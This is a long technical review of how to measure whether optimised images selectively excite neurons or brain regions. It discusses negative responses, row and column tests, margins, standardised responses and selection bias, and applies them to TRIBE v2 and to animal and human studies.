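Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* that many neurons in the visual cortex of macaques fire at an elevated rate when the animal looks at a blank grey screen. One kind of feature raises this rate, and a different kind lowers it. Negative responses therefore matter more for brain recordings than they would if neurons were silent except when a preferred feature appeared.

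Karantzas and colleagues trained encoding models on the responses of individual neurons to thousands of natural images. They kept the neurons for which the model's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the average recorded responses to new images. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). They then predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs and measured lifetime sparseness by the skewness of these responses:

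$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

where *μ* is the mean response and *σ* the standard deviation. Skewness is near 0 if the responses spread about equally far above and below the mean, and high if most are low and a few are very large. Unlike the Treves–Rolls formula, it allows negative responses, and adding a constant to every response leaves it unchanged.

Neurons counted as non-sparse if their skewness was below 2. An exponential distribution, which many theorists take as the mark of an efficient sparse code, has a skewness of 2. By this standard, 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) were non-sparse. Skewness varied continuously, so the threshold does not separate two types of neuron. Neurons with higher firing rates during the grey screen tended to be less sparse.

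These figures can be consistent with only 0.5% of V1 neurons responding strongly to an image, because the studies measured different things. A neuron with graded responses can change its firing for most images and still rarely reach half its maximum. The methods may also favour different neurons, since researchers using electrodes find neurons by their impulses and can easily miss nearly silent ones.

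For each non-sparse neuron, Karantzas and colleagues looked for the stimuli at both ends of its range in two ways:

| | Strongest response | Weakest response |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised from noise | most exciting input (MEI) | least exciting input (LEI) |
| Selected from existing images | most activating image (MAI) | least activating image (LAI) |

The program generates an LEI the same way as an MEI, except that it lowers the predicted response instead of raising it. All images had the same total contrast within the receptive field.

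These neurons' least activating images were about as similar to one another as their most activating images were, according to a model of how people judge similarity. This suggests that particular features suppressed the neurons, since otherwise the least activating images should have had little in common. In V1, both the most and least activating images contained oriented edges and textures, but the two sets differed in angle, fineness or position. In V4, a neuron might respond most to one arrangement of curves or colours and least to another.

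The team scored about 200,000 images on their similarity to each V4 neuron's most and least activating images. Together, the two scores accounted for 23% of the variation in predicted responses for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse neurons. When random images replaced both extremes, the figures were 4% and 2%. Replacing either extreme made predictions worse for non-sparse neurons, but for sparse neurons only replacing the most activating images did. Most of the variation remains unexplained even for non-sparse neurons, so two features only partly describe a neuron.

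The finding most relevant to the selectivity ratio is that one neuron's most activating images tended to drive many others in the same area strongly and a smaller number weakly. Its least activating images pushed the other neurons' responses towards both extremes. Random images had no such effect. The pattern also held when the images came from one monkey's neurons and the responses from another's, and in three visual areas of the mouse.

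### How far to trust the suppression

Most of this evidence comes from models. Karantzas and colleagues did not show the LEIs to the animals, but they did check the predictions against recorded responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. In non-sparse neurons, the test image with the lowest predicted response tended to reduce firing below the baseline. In sparse neurons, the recorded response to that image could rank anywhere, probably because most of their responses are so close to the baseline that they differ little.

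Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *A Tale of Two Tails*. They used models of V4 neurons to pick ten preferred and ten "anti-preferred" images for each neuron out of 500,000, and showed these to a macaque in a later session. Preferred images typically drove a neuron more strongly than 98.5% of randomly chosen images did, and anti-preferred images drove it more weakly than about 94% did. Anti-preferred images also produced less firing than the blank screen that immediately followed them. A rebound after suppression could explain part of that difference, but a rebound would still mean that the images had suppressed the neuron.

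Contrast is a harder problem. The preprint by Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) stated that equalising contrast ensured that differences in response reflected features. In the reviews published with *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a reviewer objected that this works mainly for neurons with linear responses. The final paper accepts that contrast may still have some effect, especially on suppression. The same reviewer questioned the V4 results because the model failed for nearly half the neurons. The team replied that they had used only neurons whose responses the model predicted well. That makes the results for those neurons more reliable, but the share of non-sparse neurons could still differ in V4 as a whole.

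The reviewer also pointed out that others had already found suppression tuned to particular natural images, and doubted that the new term was a major conceptual advance. Karantzas and colleagues added earlier work to their discussion and now put more emphasis on the features that neurons in an area share. They do not know which circuits cause the suppression. They have not measured how a neuron's preferred and suppressive features are related, but they saw no consistent relationship by eye. Gondur and colleagues likewise found that a neuron's anti-preferred feature reveals little about its preferred one.

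Units in image classifiers usually have more skewed responses than V4 neurons. Gondur and colleagues found a median skewness of 0.87 in 219 V4 neurons. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the median rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one. The responses of these units also cannot go below zero, which removes the lower end of the range. A ratio from a late layer is therefore hard to compare with one from an early layer, let alone with one from V4.

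### What a ratio built on excitation misses

Suppression affects the ratio only by lowering the background, so it can hide excitation elsewhere, as MT's negative response does for Bladon and Bent's V2 image. This is likely to be common, since the most activating image for one neuron often excites some neurons and suppresses others.

Using absolute firing rates avoids negative numbers but makes the ratio depend on the baseline. If an image raises the target's rate by 30 impulses per second and leaves all other neurons at their baseline, the ratio is 31 when every baseline is 1 and 4 when every baseline is 10. Non-sparse neurons tend to have higher baselines, so images for them would look less selective even if those images affected no other neuron.

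The ratio also doesn't work for LEIs. An image that suppresses its target to −0.5 while the others average 0.1 has a ratio of −5. So does an image that excites its target to 0.5 while the others average −0.1.

Suppression can also change what a selective image shows. Suppose curves excite neurons A and B equally, at 1, while stripes lower B's response by 0.8 and have no effect on A. An image of curves alone is the MEI for both neurons, with a ratio of 1. Adding stripes leaves A's response at 1 but lowers B's to 0.2, which raises the ratio for A to 5. Nguyen and colleagues value selective stimuli partly because they should contain only features that belong to the target, but the more selective image here contains stripes, which have no effect on A.

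## Other measures of specificity

The selectivity ratio divides by the average response of the other units. This average can hide a strong response from one of them, and it may be negative or close to zero. Several other measures avoid the averaging, the division, or both. Some compare responses within a row of the response matrix, and others compare them within a column.

### Rows and columns

Let *a_i(x_k)* be the response of unit *i* to the image made for unit *k*. An image passes the row test if its target responds to it more than any other unit does:

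$$a_i(x_i) > a_j(x_i) \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

A unit passes the column test if it responds to its own image more than to any image made for another unit:

$$a_i(x_i) > a_i(x_k) \quad \text{for every } k \neq i$$

The column test is unaffected by differences in gain, which is how strongly a unit's recorded response changes for a given change in its underlying activity. Suppose the image for unit A produces an underlying activity of 1.0 in A and 0.5 in B, while the image for B does the reverse. If A's gain is 1 and B's is 3, the recorded responses to A's image are 1.0 in A and 1.5 in B, so the image fails the row test. In the column test, A responds at 1.0 to its own image and 0.5 to B's, and B responds at 3.0 to its own image and 1.5 to A's, so both units pass, as they would with any other gains.

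Gains differ in brain imaging. The fMRI signal depends on how much blood flow rises relative to the tissue's use of oxygen, and *Variability of the coupling of blood flow and oxygen metabolism responses* reports that this relation varies between brain regions. It also varies within a region, between weak and strong stimuli, but this does not invalidate a column test as long as more activity always gives more signal.

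Converting recordings to z-scores, as d'Ascoli and colleagues did for TRIBE v2, puts the recorded signals on a common scale, but not the model's predictions. When a model is trained to minimise squared error, its predictions vary less where the signal is harder to predict. If it can explain only a quarter of a vertex's variance, its best predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the signal.

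The column test has its own weakness, in that some images, such as high-contrast ones, may excite every unit and make several of them fail the test. Row comparisons avoid this problem because all the responses come from the same image.

The table applies both tests to the matrix of Bladon and Bent.

| Region | Response to its own image | Strongest other region for that image | Strongest response to another region's image |
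|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.155 | V2, 0.123 | V2's image, 0.158 |
| V2 | 0.138 | V1, 0.158 | V3's image, 0.127 |
| V3 | 0.179 | V4, 0.251 | V4's image, 0.128 |
| V4 | 0.292 | FFA, 0.144 | V3's image, 0.251 |
| MT | 0.490 | FFA, 0.152 | FFA's image, 0.189 |
| FFA | 0.339 | MT, 0.189 | MT's image, 0.152 |
| PPA | 0.266 | V4, 0.132 | V4's image, 0.073 |

The row test fails for V2 and V3, and the column test fails only for V1. The V1 failure is tiny (0.003) and may arise because the program had to keep the response in the rest of the cortex low as well as raise V1's. V1's image does produce a lower response than V2's image in all six other regions.

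V3 passes the column test comfortably, so a difference in gain could explain why its image excites V4 more than it excites V3. V4 has a higher average response to the seven images than any other region. But V3's image drives V4 to 86% of the level V4's own image reaches, so the two images must have a lot in common for the model.

Passing the column test inside a model is weak evidence of specificity. If a program maximised each unit's activation alone and always found the highest peak, no other image could activate a unit more than its own image did, so every unit would pass or tie. The hartebeest unit would pass even if its image excited the impala unit just as much. Column tests are much more informative in a real brain, where a pass isn't guaranteed because the model may be wrong about what excites a neuron.

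### Testing images on mouse neurons

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues ran such a test on the primary visual cortex of five mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 photographs while recording over 2,000 neurons with a microscope that detects calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. They trained a network to predict each neuron's response and used gradient ascent to make most exciting inputs (MEIs) for 150 neurons per mouse. On later days, they found the same neurons again and showed the mouse all 150 MEIs, 20 times each. They gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast, which deals with the main weakness of column comparisons.

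Walker and colleagues show each neuron's responses to all 150 MEIs in a matrix, and report that the images consistently excited their target neurons more. Their matrix has one row per neuron, so its rows correspond to columns here. They scaled each neuron's responses so that its highest response was 1. This removes gain, but readers can no longer tell from the matrix whether an image excited its target more than it excited the other neurons.

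Some of the specificity may come from differences in receptive-field position, which Burg and colleagues removed by centring their stimuli on each neuron's receptive field. The 150 neurons were also a favourable sample, because Walker and colleagues chose cells that responded reliably and that their models predicted well.

They also compared each MEI with other images chosen for the same neuron, which is a stricter test than comparing it with images made for different neurons. The first was the best image according to a simpler, linear model. The second was the best Gabor patch, a small striped pattern that textbooks describe as the ideal stimulus for V1. The third was the photograph, out of 5,000 new ones, that was best when cropped to the shape and position of the MEI, and the fourth was the same photograph uncropped.

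| Rival image | Neurons tested | MEI better | MEI significantly better | Rival significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The MEIs usually won, but about a quarter of the neurons responded more to the best cropped photograph.

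The model predicted that, for 150 neurons of one mouse, an average of only 1.6% of the cropped photographs (about 80 out of 5,000) would reach half the response to the MEI, and 0.04% (about two) would reach three-quarters. These predictions show that an MEI is an unusually good stimulus for its neuron. But they concern one neuron at a time, so the same image could still excite hundreds of others.

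### Testing images on people

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, ran a column test with fMRI. Their encoding model feeds video frames through Inception V3, an image classifier, and predicts brain responses as weighted sums of the classifier's activations. They made images for five regions: visual area V3, the object area LO, the face area FFA, the body area EBA and the scene area RSC. They then scanned people viewing the images.

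In the first test, two people saw the images. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant at the 5% level in EBA, FFA and RSC for the first person, but only in FFA for the second. So four of the ten comparisons were significant, compared with an average of about 0.5 expected by chance.

For the second test, Shinkle and Lescroart made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. Again, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. This preference was significant in V3, EBA and FFA but not in RSC, and LO did not show it. The second test gives the stronger result because it shows that the images do not depend on quirks of one person's brain or of the model fitted to it.

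The objective already favoured specific images. Shinkle and Lescroart standardised each region's weights, partly because signal strength affects the size of the weights, and then subtracted the average weights of all five regions from the target's. Since the predictions are weighted sums, this is equivalent to maximising the target's standardised response minus the mean standardised response of the five. Bladon and Bent also subtract a mean but do not standardise. The scans don't show how much the subtraction helped, and the reported tests don't establish that an FFA image excites FFA more than it excites EBA.

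A column test is much easier to pass if the rival images are only average. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) scanned six people as they viewed images predicted to excite a region strongly and others predicted to produce an average response. The first kind produced stronger responses in the target regions, which were EBA, part of FFA and an area for written words. But the images chosen for the part of FFA also produced stronger responses than average images in most of the other face areas. The advantage over average images was larger in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately, so a region may fail a column test because the model is poor.

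*NeuroVolve* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to 378 regions. It starts with a natural image that produces a near-average response and changes it until a model predicts the desired response, such as a higher or lower one in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. In a scanner, responses in many regions changed in the same direction as they did for natural photographs with high or low responses. But they differed from the responses to those photographs in 78 regions for the images meant to raise the response and in 84 for those meant to lower it. The optimised "high" images suppressed scene areas more, probably because they showed faces with little background. Testing every region separately takes more scanning and statistics than a single ratio, but it shows where the side effects are.

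Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, compared only predicted responses. Using encoding models of 20 people, they made images for four parts of the amygdala and for other regions, then compared each part's predicted response to its own images with its predicted response to the rest. The difference was significant for three of the four parts, with a mean between 0.5 and 1.3 times its standard deviation across people. For the fourth part, the mean was 0.3 times the standard deviation. They adjusted for colour and for the amount of coarse and fine detail, so that an image would not score higher merely because it was, for example, redder.

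A control in the same study tested whether optimisation produces distinct images for any set of targets. Jang and Kragel trained a classifier to identify which part of the amygdala an image was made for, and it was right 70% of the time. When they divided the amygdala's voxels into four random groups and made images for those, accuracy fell to 27%, about chance. The differences between the images therefore depend on real differences between the parts, at least as the models represent them.

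### Difference, margin and rank

The simplest replacement for the ratio is the difference from background, *D = t − m*. It works when *m* is zero or negative, and it doesn't change when the same constant is added to every response. All responses must be in comparable units, because a difference of 0.2 means little unless we know how large responses usually are.

The difference also has the ratio's other fault, which is averaging. MT's response of −0.448 to V1's image adds 0.075 to the difference whether the image is scored for V1 or V2. The difference for V2 is larger with V1's image (0.156) than with V2's own image (0.125).

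The runner-up margin replaces the mean with the highest response in the comparison set:

$$M = t - \max_{j \neq i} a_j(x_i)$$

The margin is positive exactly when the image passes the row test, and suppressing a region whose response was already low cannot improve it. Bladon and Bent's earlier run for FFA, which penalised only V4 and MT, shows the advantage over the ratio. If the four regions with unreported responses responded as they did in the main run, the ratio was negative, but the margin was 0.179, compared with 0.150 in the main run.

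The margin has the disadvantage of depending on only one non-target response, which may be noisy. For the FFA image, that response comes from MT, the smallest region in the set and one whose predictions change with irrelevant details such as a silent soundtrack. In a large set, noise also lowers the margin systematically, because the highest of many noisy measurements has usually been raised by noise. Suppose the target responds at 1.0, and 100 other units all have a true response of 0.2, with measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest measured response among the other units will be about 0.45 on average, so the margin will be about 0.55 instead of 0.8. Averaging 20 repeats, as Walker and colleagues did, would raise it to about 0.74. An author could also subtract the mean of the five or ten highest non-target responses, but would have to choose the number beforehand.

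The rank of the target is 1 plus the number of units that respond more than it does. Chen and colleagues' count of stronger units is the same measure without the added 1. Rank depends only on the order of the responses, so it doesn't change under any rescaling applied equally to all units, even a non-linear one. But it discards most of the information in the responses. V1 and MT both rank first, with margins of 0.032 and 0.338, and V2 and V3 both rank second, although V3 misses first place by more than three times as much as V2. Rank is more useful in a layer of thousands of units, where it can distinguish a target in second place from one in 500th.

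An image can score well on any of these measures without exciting its target. For example, if an image leaves the target at zero and pushes the other six regions to −0.5, its difference and margin are both 0.5, higher than for any of the seven images, and its rank is 1. Reports should therefore give the target activation alongside each measure.

### Results for the seven images

The table gives the measures for Bladon and Bent's images, calculated from their matrix. The margin from noise uses each region's lift over noise instead of its raw response. The last column is a margin between standardised responses.

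| Image | Difference | Margin | Margin from noise | Rank | Softmax share | Standardised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.194 | 0.032 | 0.051 | 1 | 32% | 0.14 |
| V2 | 0.125 | −0.020 | −0.039 | 2 | 22% | 0.02 |
| V3 | 0.070 | −0.072 | −0.027 | 2 | 19% | 0.40 |
| V4 | 0.218 | 0.148 | 0.053 | 1 | 57% | 0.97 |
| MT | 0.443 | 0.338 | 0.528 | 1 | 91% | 1.19 |
| FFA | 0.333 | 0.150 | −0.040 | 1 | 71% | 0.86 |
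| PPA | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.149 | 1 | 64% | 2.07 |

The difference, the margin and the softmax share all rank MT first and V1, V2 and V3 last, which fits the matrix much better than the ratios do. They also give PPA a respectable score, although it has the lowest ratio.

The margin from noise shows that the choice of zero point can change the result. Moving the zero by the same amount for every region changes neither the difference nor the margin. Measuring from noise moves it by a different amount for each region, from −0.210 in MT to 0.044 in V4. The FFA image then fails because it raises MT's response more than FFA's. These unequal shifts also reduce V4's margin by almost two-thirds. Whether FFA's image is selective therefore depends on whether MT's low response to noise is a sensible zero point, which can't be decided by a formula.

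### Softmax share

The softmax share turns the row into proportions that add up to 1, using the softmax function with an adjustable temperature *τ*:

$$P = \frac{e^{t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}$$

Image classifiers use a temperature of 1. Like the margin, the share does not change if every response goes up by the same amount.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that this amount can even vary from image to image. It describes a classifier altered so that one corner of a late layer adds the same quantity to every category's score. The probabilities don't change, but heatmaps that use the raw scores to show which parts of an image matter become badly distorted. A column test on raw scores would have the same problem, because the added quantity would differ between the images it compares. Differences, margins, ranks and shares within a row would be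 unaffected.

The choice of temperature *τ* is arbitrary because TRIBE v2's regions are not competing categories. At *τ* = 1, the shares of the seven images range only from 15% to 21%, close to the 14% that an image exciting all regions equally would get. At *τ* = 0.1, the value used in the table, the shares range from 19% to 91%. Multiplying every response by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10, so the share, unlike the ratio, depends on the units of measurement.

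The temperature also determines which other measure the share resembles. When it is high compared with the differences between responses,

$$P \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n^2\tau}\,(t - m)$$

so for a fixed number of units *n* the share follows the difference from background. When it is very low, the strongest rival dominates the sum and the share follows the margin.

Adding quiet units to the comparison lowers the target's share. If the FFA comparison included all 360 regions of the atlas and the 353 extra ones responded at zero, FFA's share would drop from 71% to 7.5% while its margin stayed the same. Shares are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. A share can also rise without any increase in the target's response, which is why *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* avoided it as an objective.

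### Standardised responses

To correct for gain and still compare along a row, one can standardise each unit's response against its own responses to a collection of natural images:

$$z_i(x) = \frac{a_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here *μ_i* and *σ_i* are the mean and standard deviation of unit *i*'s responses to the collection. A value of 3 means the unit's response to the image is three standard deviations above its mean response to the photographs. Standardising cancels any constant gain or offset, so the margin or the difference between standardised responses does not favour units that respond strongly to everything. Gu and colleagues instead standardised recorded responses over all the images they showed, including the optimised ones.

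The measure needs every unit's responses to the same collection of stimuli. Bladon and Bent tested only two natural stimuli, both faces, and report only FFA's response to them, so nobody can calculate the measure from their paper. Obtaining it would take little computation, because the model can predict the responses to a photograph in one pass, whereas optimising each image takes 3,000 steps.

As a rough substitute, the last column of the table standardises each region against its responses to the seven optimised images. The spread of these responses is 0.33 in MT and 0.06 in V3, a fivefold difference that the raw margins do not account for. After the correction, all seven targets come first in their rows, although V2 only barely leads V1. PPA has the largest margin, because its image excites every other region less than that region's average. Even the runner-up, V4, responds at 0.132, below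 its average of 0.165 over the seven images.

Seven images are far too few for reliable means and standard deviations, and optimised images are an odd reference. Still, the result suggests that V3 failed the row test partly because of gain, which is consistent with it passing the column test.

With natural images, the result depends on the collection, since one full of portraits would raise FFA's mean and make a face image look less exceptional. It also depends on lifetime sparseness. A unit that responds at 10 to 1% of photographs and at 0 to the rest gets a standardised response of about 10 for its own image, while a unit that responds at 10 to half of them gets 1. In a layer with both kinds of unit, the sparse ones would dominate every row in which they responded. If a unit hardly responds to any photograph, *σ_i* is close to zero and the score becomes as unstable as a ratio with a small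 background.

For a single cell, neuroscientists often divide by the spread within each kind of stimulus instead. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* scores a cell's preference for faces over objects in this way:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{face}} - \mu_{\text{object}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\text{face}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{object}}^2\right)}}$$

It also reports the normalised index. If a cell averages 12 impulses for faces and 10 for objects, with a standard deviation of 2 for each, *d′* is 1 and the index is 0.09. Raising the cell's baseline by 10 impulses would leave *d′* at 1 but reduce the index to about 0.05. Like the column test, *d′* compares one cell's responses to different images. It needs several images of each kind, so an experimenter would have to make several optimised images for each unit.

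### When the plain ratio is adequate

The ratio remains a reasonable choice when zero means silence and responses can't be negative, as with firing rates or the hidden units of many classifiers. The author should also have fixed the comparison set in advance, and the background should be several times its own standard error. Under these conditions, the ratio has the advantage that, unlike the difference and the margin, it doesn't depend on the units of measurement. For an experimenter who wants to excite one neuron with as little activity elsewhere as possible, the proportion may be what matters. The author should still report the target's rank with the ratio, since another neuron or unit can respond more strongly than the target even when the ratio is high.

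None of the seven TRIBE v2 images meets the condition about zero. The V4 image comes closest to having a usable ratio, because its background is well above zero and the target clearly ranks first. However, its ratio falls from 4.0 to 2.2 when measured from noise.

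## What a high ratio shows about the model and the brain

With a sensible zero point and comparison set, a high selectivity ratio for an FFA image is direct evidence that the image excites the modelled FFA more than other modelled regions. It isn't direct evidence of what FFA normally responds to, because a texture unrelated to faces might excite the modelled FFA selectively. It also isn't direct evidence that the image would excite FFA selectively in a person's brain, because the model may be wrong about how a brain would respond.

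### Specificity within the model

TRIBE v2 gives nearly the same prediction every time for a given image, so listing every region's response is enough to show whether that image is specific within the model.

It is harder to draw conclusions about the model itself, such as that it has learned a distinct preference for FFA. The loss that Bladon and Bent used rewards target activation *t* and penalises *m*, here the mean activation of the rest of the cortex. The same model then supplies the responses for the ratio. This is circular, because the ratio measures much the same thing that the program was set up to improve. Leaving aside the penalty on the spectrum, a small step of size *ε* up the gradient of *t − m* changes that difference by approximately

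$$\Delta(t-m) \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla (t-m) \rVert^2$$

which is never negative. The difference will therefore rise for almost any target, including a patch of cortex chosen at random.

How much the difference rises and which other regions respond can be informative. The images for V2 and V3 each excite a neighbouring area more than the target, so the objective doesn't guarantee success. Repeating the procedure for arbitrary patches of cortex could help show whether the FFA result is unusual. The patches could come from a method Strawa used to test whether TRIBE v2's predicted maps lined up with known anatomy. He compared the maps with copies rotated around a spherical model of the cortex, which keeps a map's shape but moves it to the wrong place. Rotating FFA's outline in the same way would give patches of about the same size and shape elsewhere. A hundred patches with five restarts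 each would take 500 runs, compared with 35 in Bladon and Bent's study. If the FFA image were no more selective than the images for these patches, its ratio would mostly reflect the power of the optimiser. Jang and Kragel used random groups of amygdala voxels for a similar purpose.

Strawa also ran his analysis on two artificial stand-ins for TRIBE v2, one with a map of the visual field built in and one without. For direction from the centre of gaze, the correlation with the human map was 0.997 with the built-in map and −0.01 without it. For distance from the centre, the stand-in without a map still produced a weak but significant correlation in one of four random seeds, so he had reason to be cautious about that measure when he applied it to TRIBE v2.

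The ratio would fail this kind of check. In the simple linear model with seven units, subtracting the mean gave a ratio of −6 whether the units had almost nothing in common or were nearly identical, so no one could tell from that ratio alone whether the model had distinct units.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Baker, Hutchison and Kanwisher raised a related problem in their 2007 letter disputing how the 2006 FFA study had selected its voxels. If researchers use the same data to find each voxel's preferred category and to measure how strong the preference is, noise alone can look like selectivity. They demonstrated this by reproducing the apparent selectivity with data from outside the brain.

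Suppose a voxel's measured responses to four categories are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the four will be 1.03 on average, and the other three will average −0.34. The voxel therefore seems to prefer one category by 1.37 standard deviations. Averaging over thousands of voxels doesn't remove this bias, because each voxel's preference is calculated for whichever category came out highest. In a second set of measurements, the expected preference for that same category is zero. This is why McGugin and colleagues sorted voxels with half of their data and measured responses in the other half.

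Running TRIBE v2 a second time wouldn't provide the same protection as a second scan, because scanner noise changes between measurements and the model's errors don't. If TRIBE v2 overestimates FFA's response to some texture, it will do so every time it processes the same image. An independent test requires a separately trained model or brain recordings.

The same reasoning applies to the restarts, because Bladon and Bent ran five for each region and chose the image with the highest target activation. The highest of five values from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If target activation varied between restarts with a standard deviation of 0.03, the chosen image would typically exceed the average one by 0.035. The reported activation is correct for the chosen image, but it overstates what the method usually produces.

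Lift over noise has the same bias, because it compares the best of five optimised images with the mean of five noise images. An excess of 0.035 would be about a tenth of FFA's lift of 0.359, but about a quarter of V2's lift of 0.143. Comparing the mean of all five optimised images with the noise mean would remove the bias.

Choosing the restart with the highest ratio would be worse. Suppose the target activation is always 0.339 and the background has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An image with the average background has a ratio of 6.8. The lowest of five backgrounds is about 0.027 on average, which gives a ratio of nearly 13. Running five restarts and keeping the one with the highest ratio could therefore almost double the reported ratio.

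### Does the image show what normally excites the region?

Bladon and Bent's photograph and line drawing of a face give some context for the FFA result.

| Image | Predicted FFA activation |
|---|---|
| Random noise (mean of five) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image activates FFA about four times as strongly as the photograph. Bladon and Bent call it a super-stimulus, and write that this high activation doesn't mean the model treats it as a face in any everyday sense. The image might exaggerate the features that make real faces effective, or it might contain patterns that exploit a quirk of the model. The ratio can't distinguish between these explanations, because either kind of image could activate the other regions only weakly.

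Bladon and Bent acknowledge that comparing one photograph with one drawing gives only a rough idea of scale. They tested no photographs of anything else, so the table doesn't show that 0.080 is high for a photograph. They also don't mention equalising contrast, so a difference in contrast could account for some of the gap.

Comparison with a single photograph is especially weak evidence that the optimised image beats all natural ones. If predicted FFA activation for photographs of faces were normally distributed with a mean of 0.080 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the best of 72,000 such photographs would be expected to reach about 0.34, the same as the optimised image.

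*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using two-second videos instead of still images. Its program combines words from a list of visual attributes into prompts for an image generator, and an encoding model scores the results. The program keeps the best prompts, mixes and alters them, and repeats the process. It then animates the best image and searches for the most effective kind of movement in the same way. On average, the finished videos scored higher than 99.8% of clips from Moments in Time, a large collection of short videos, and 95.8% of the videos that neuroscientists use to locate these regions in a scanner. Some natural videos still scored higher, including about 1,400 from Moments in Time if the comparison used all 715,334 usable clips.

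Tang and colleagues also looked at which features of ordinary videos go with a strong predicted response. For each region, they chose 100 natural clips that covered the full range of predicted responses and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate the content. The predicted response in MT correlated at 0.84 with the amount of biological motion, such as walking. The predicted response in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in social perception, correlated at 0.73 with people acting together. The optimised videos for each region scored highly on the same property. This agreement suggests that an optimised stimulus shows what normally excites a region, at least in the model, and it is much better evidence of that than a selectivity ratio.

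The content of Tang and colleagues' videos partly reflects how they set up the search. In the main comparison, they let the prompts vary only in attributes relevant to each region, so a face in an FFA video is less surprising than it looks. They removed this restriction when they mapped preferences along the side of the brain. The search also maximises only the target region's mean response, so a video for FFA could excite the neighbouring body area just as strongly and get the same score. A stronger response than natural videos produce is therefore not evidence of specificity.

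Bladon and Bent's images show that activation reveals little about an image's content. Their colour FFA image has a layer of high-frequency texture over the face, yet its activation was only about 1% higher than the greyscale image's. They argue that the texture contributes to the colour image's activation, so the greyscale figure better measures the response to face-like features. This is plausible, but they did not measure the texture's contribution. Blurring the texture away and running the image through the model again would measure it. Covering the eyes in the greyscale image would test whether the modelled FFA responds to them.

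The FFA restart with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. In their figure of all 35 images, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five FFA images with the clearest face their method had produced, and they disclose the replacement in the caption. They recommend choosing representative images by eye, not by activation. That is reasonable for illustration, but it repeats the problem that Baker, Hutchison and Kanwisher identified. If someone chooses an image because it looks like a face, its appearance is no longer good evidence that the method produces faces. A fairer test would be to give volunteers all the original images, unlabelled, and ask them to match each one to a description of a region's known preference. With seven regions, guesses would be right about one time in seven.

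A still image can show at most part of what normally excites MT. Bladon and Bent interpret the streaks in their MT images as implied motion, and cite earlier fMRI work in which still pictures with implied motion activated the human motion area. But they can't tell whether the modelled MT prefers real motion or only its visual traces. Tang and colleagues found that freezing their optimised videos on the first frame lowered the model's predicted response by 0.61 arbitrary units in MT and 0.14 in FFA. Still images therefore probably miss more of what excites MT than of what excites FFA.

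### Images that suit only one model

A model's prediction is the brain's true response plus an error. An optimiser searching for the highest prediction will favour images with a high true response and images whose response the model overestimates. With a background-subtracted objective, it will also favour images whose background the model underestimates. Training keeps these errors small on average for stimuli like those in the training data, but does not ensure this for unusual images.

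Still images are already unusual for TRIBE v2, which was trained on films and recorded speech. Bladon and Bent call a still image repeated for 64 frames mildly outside the range of its training data. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), which turns photographs into motionless three-second videos, calls the mismatch significant. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026), which compared TRIBE v2 with an fMRI study of people looking at data visualisations, gives a similar warning about silent, static images. It found agreement mainly in perceptual regions.

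Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, measured how well optimised images transfer between models, using two kinds of model of the same macaque V4 neurons. The Gaussian model takes its features from a pretrained image classifier and reads them at a fixed position for each neuron. The Attention model learns its features from the neural recordings and can shift the position from image to image. They picked 90 neurons at random from those that both models predicted well, made images for each neuron with one set of five models, and scored the images with a separate set.

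The study also compared images made by ordinary gradient ascent with images made by a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture step by step. The diffusion model was steered towards a high predicted response. The comparison used the best of three images for each neuron and method. The table gives the mean predicted response of the target neurons.

| Images made with | Scored by | Gradient ascent | Diffusion |
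|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian models | other Gaussian models | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian models | Attention models | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention models | other Attention models | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention models | Gaussian models | 4.42 | 5.50 |

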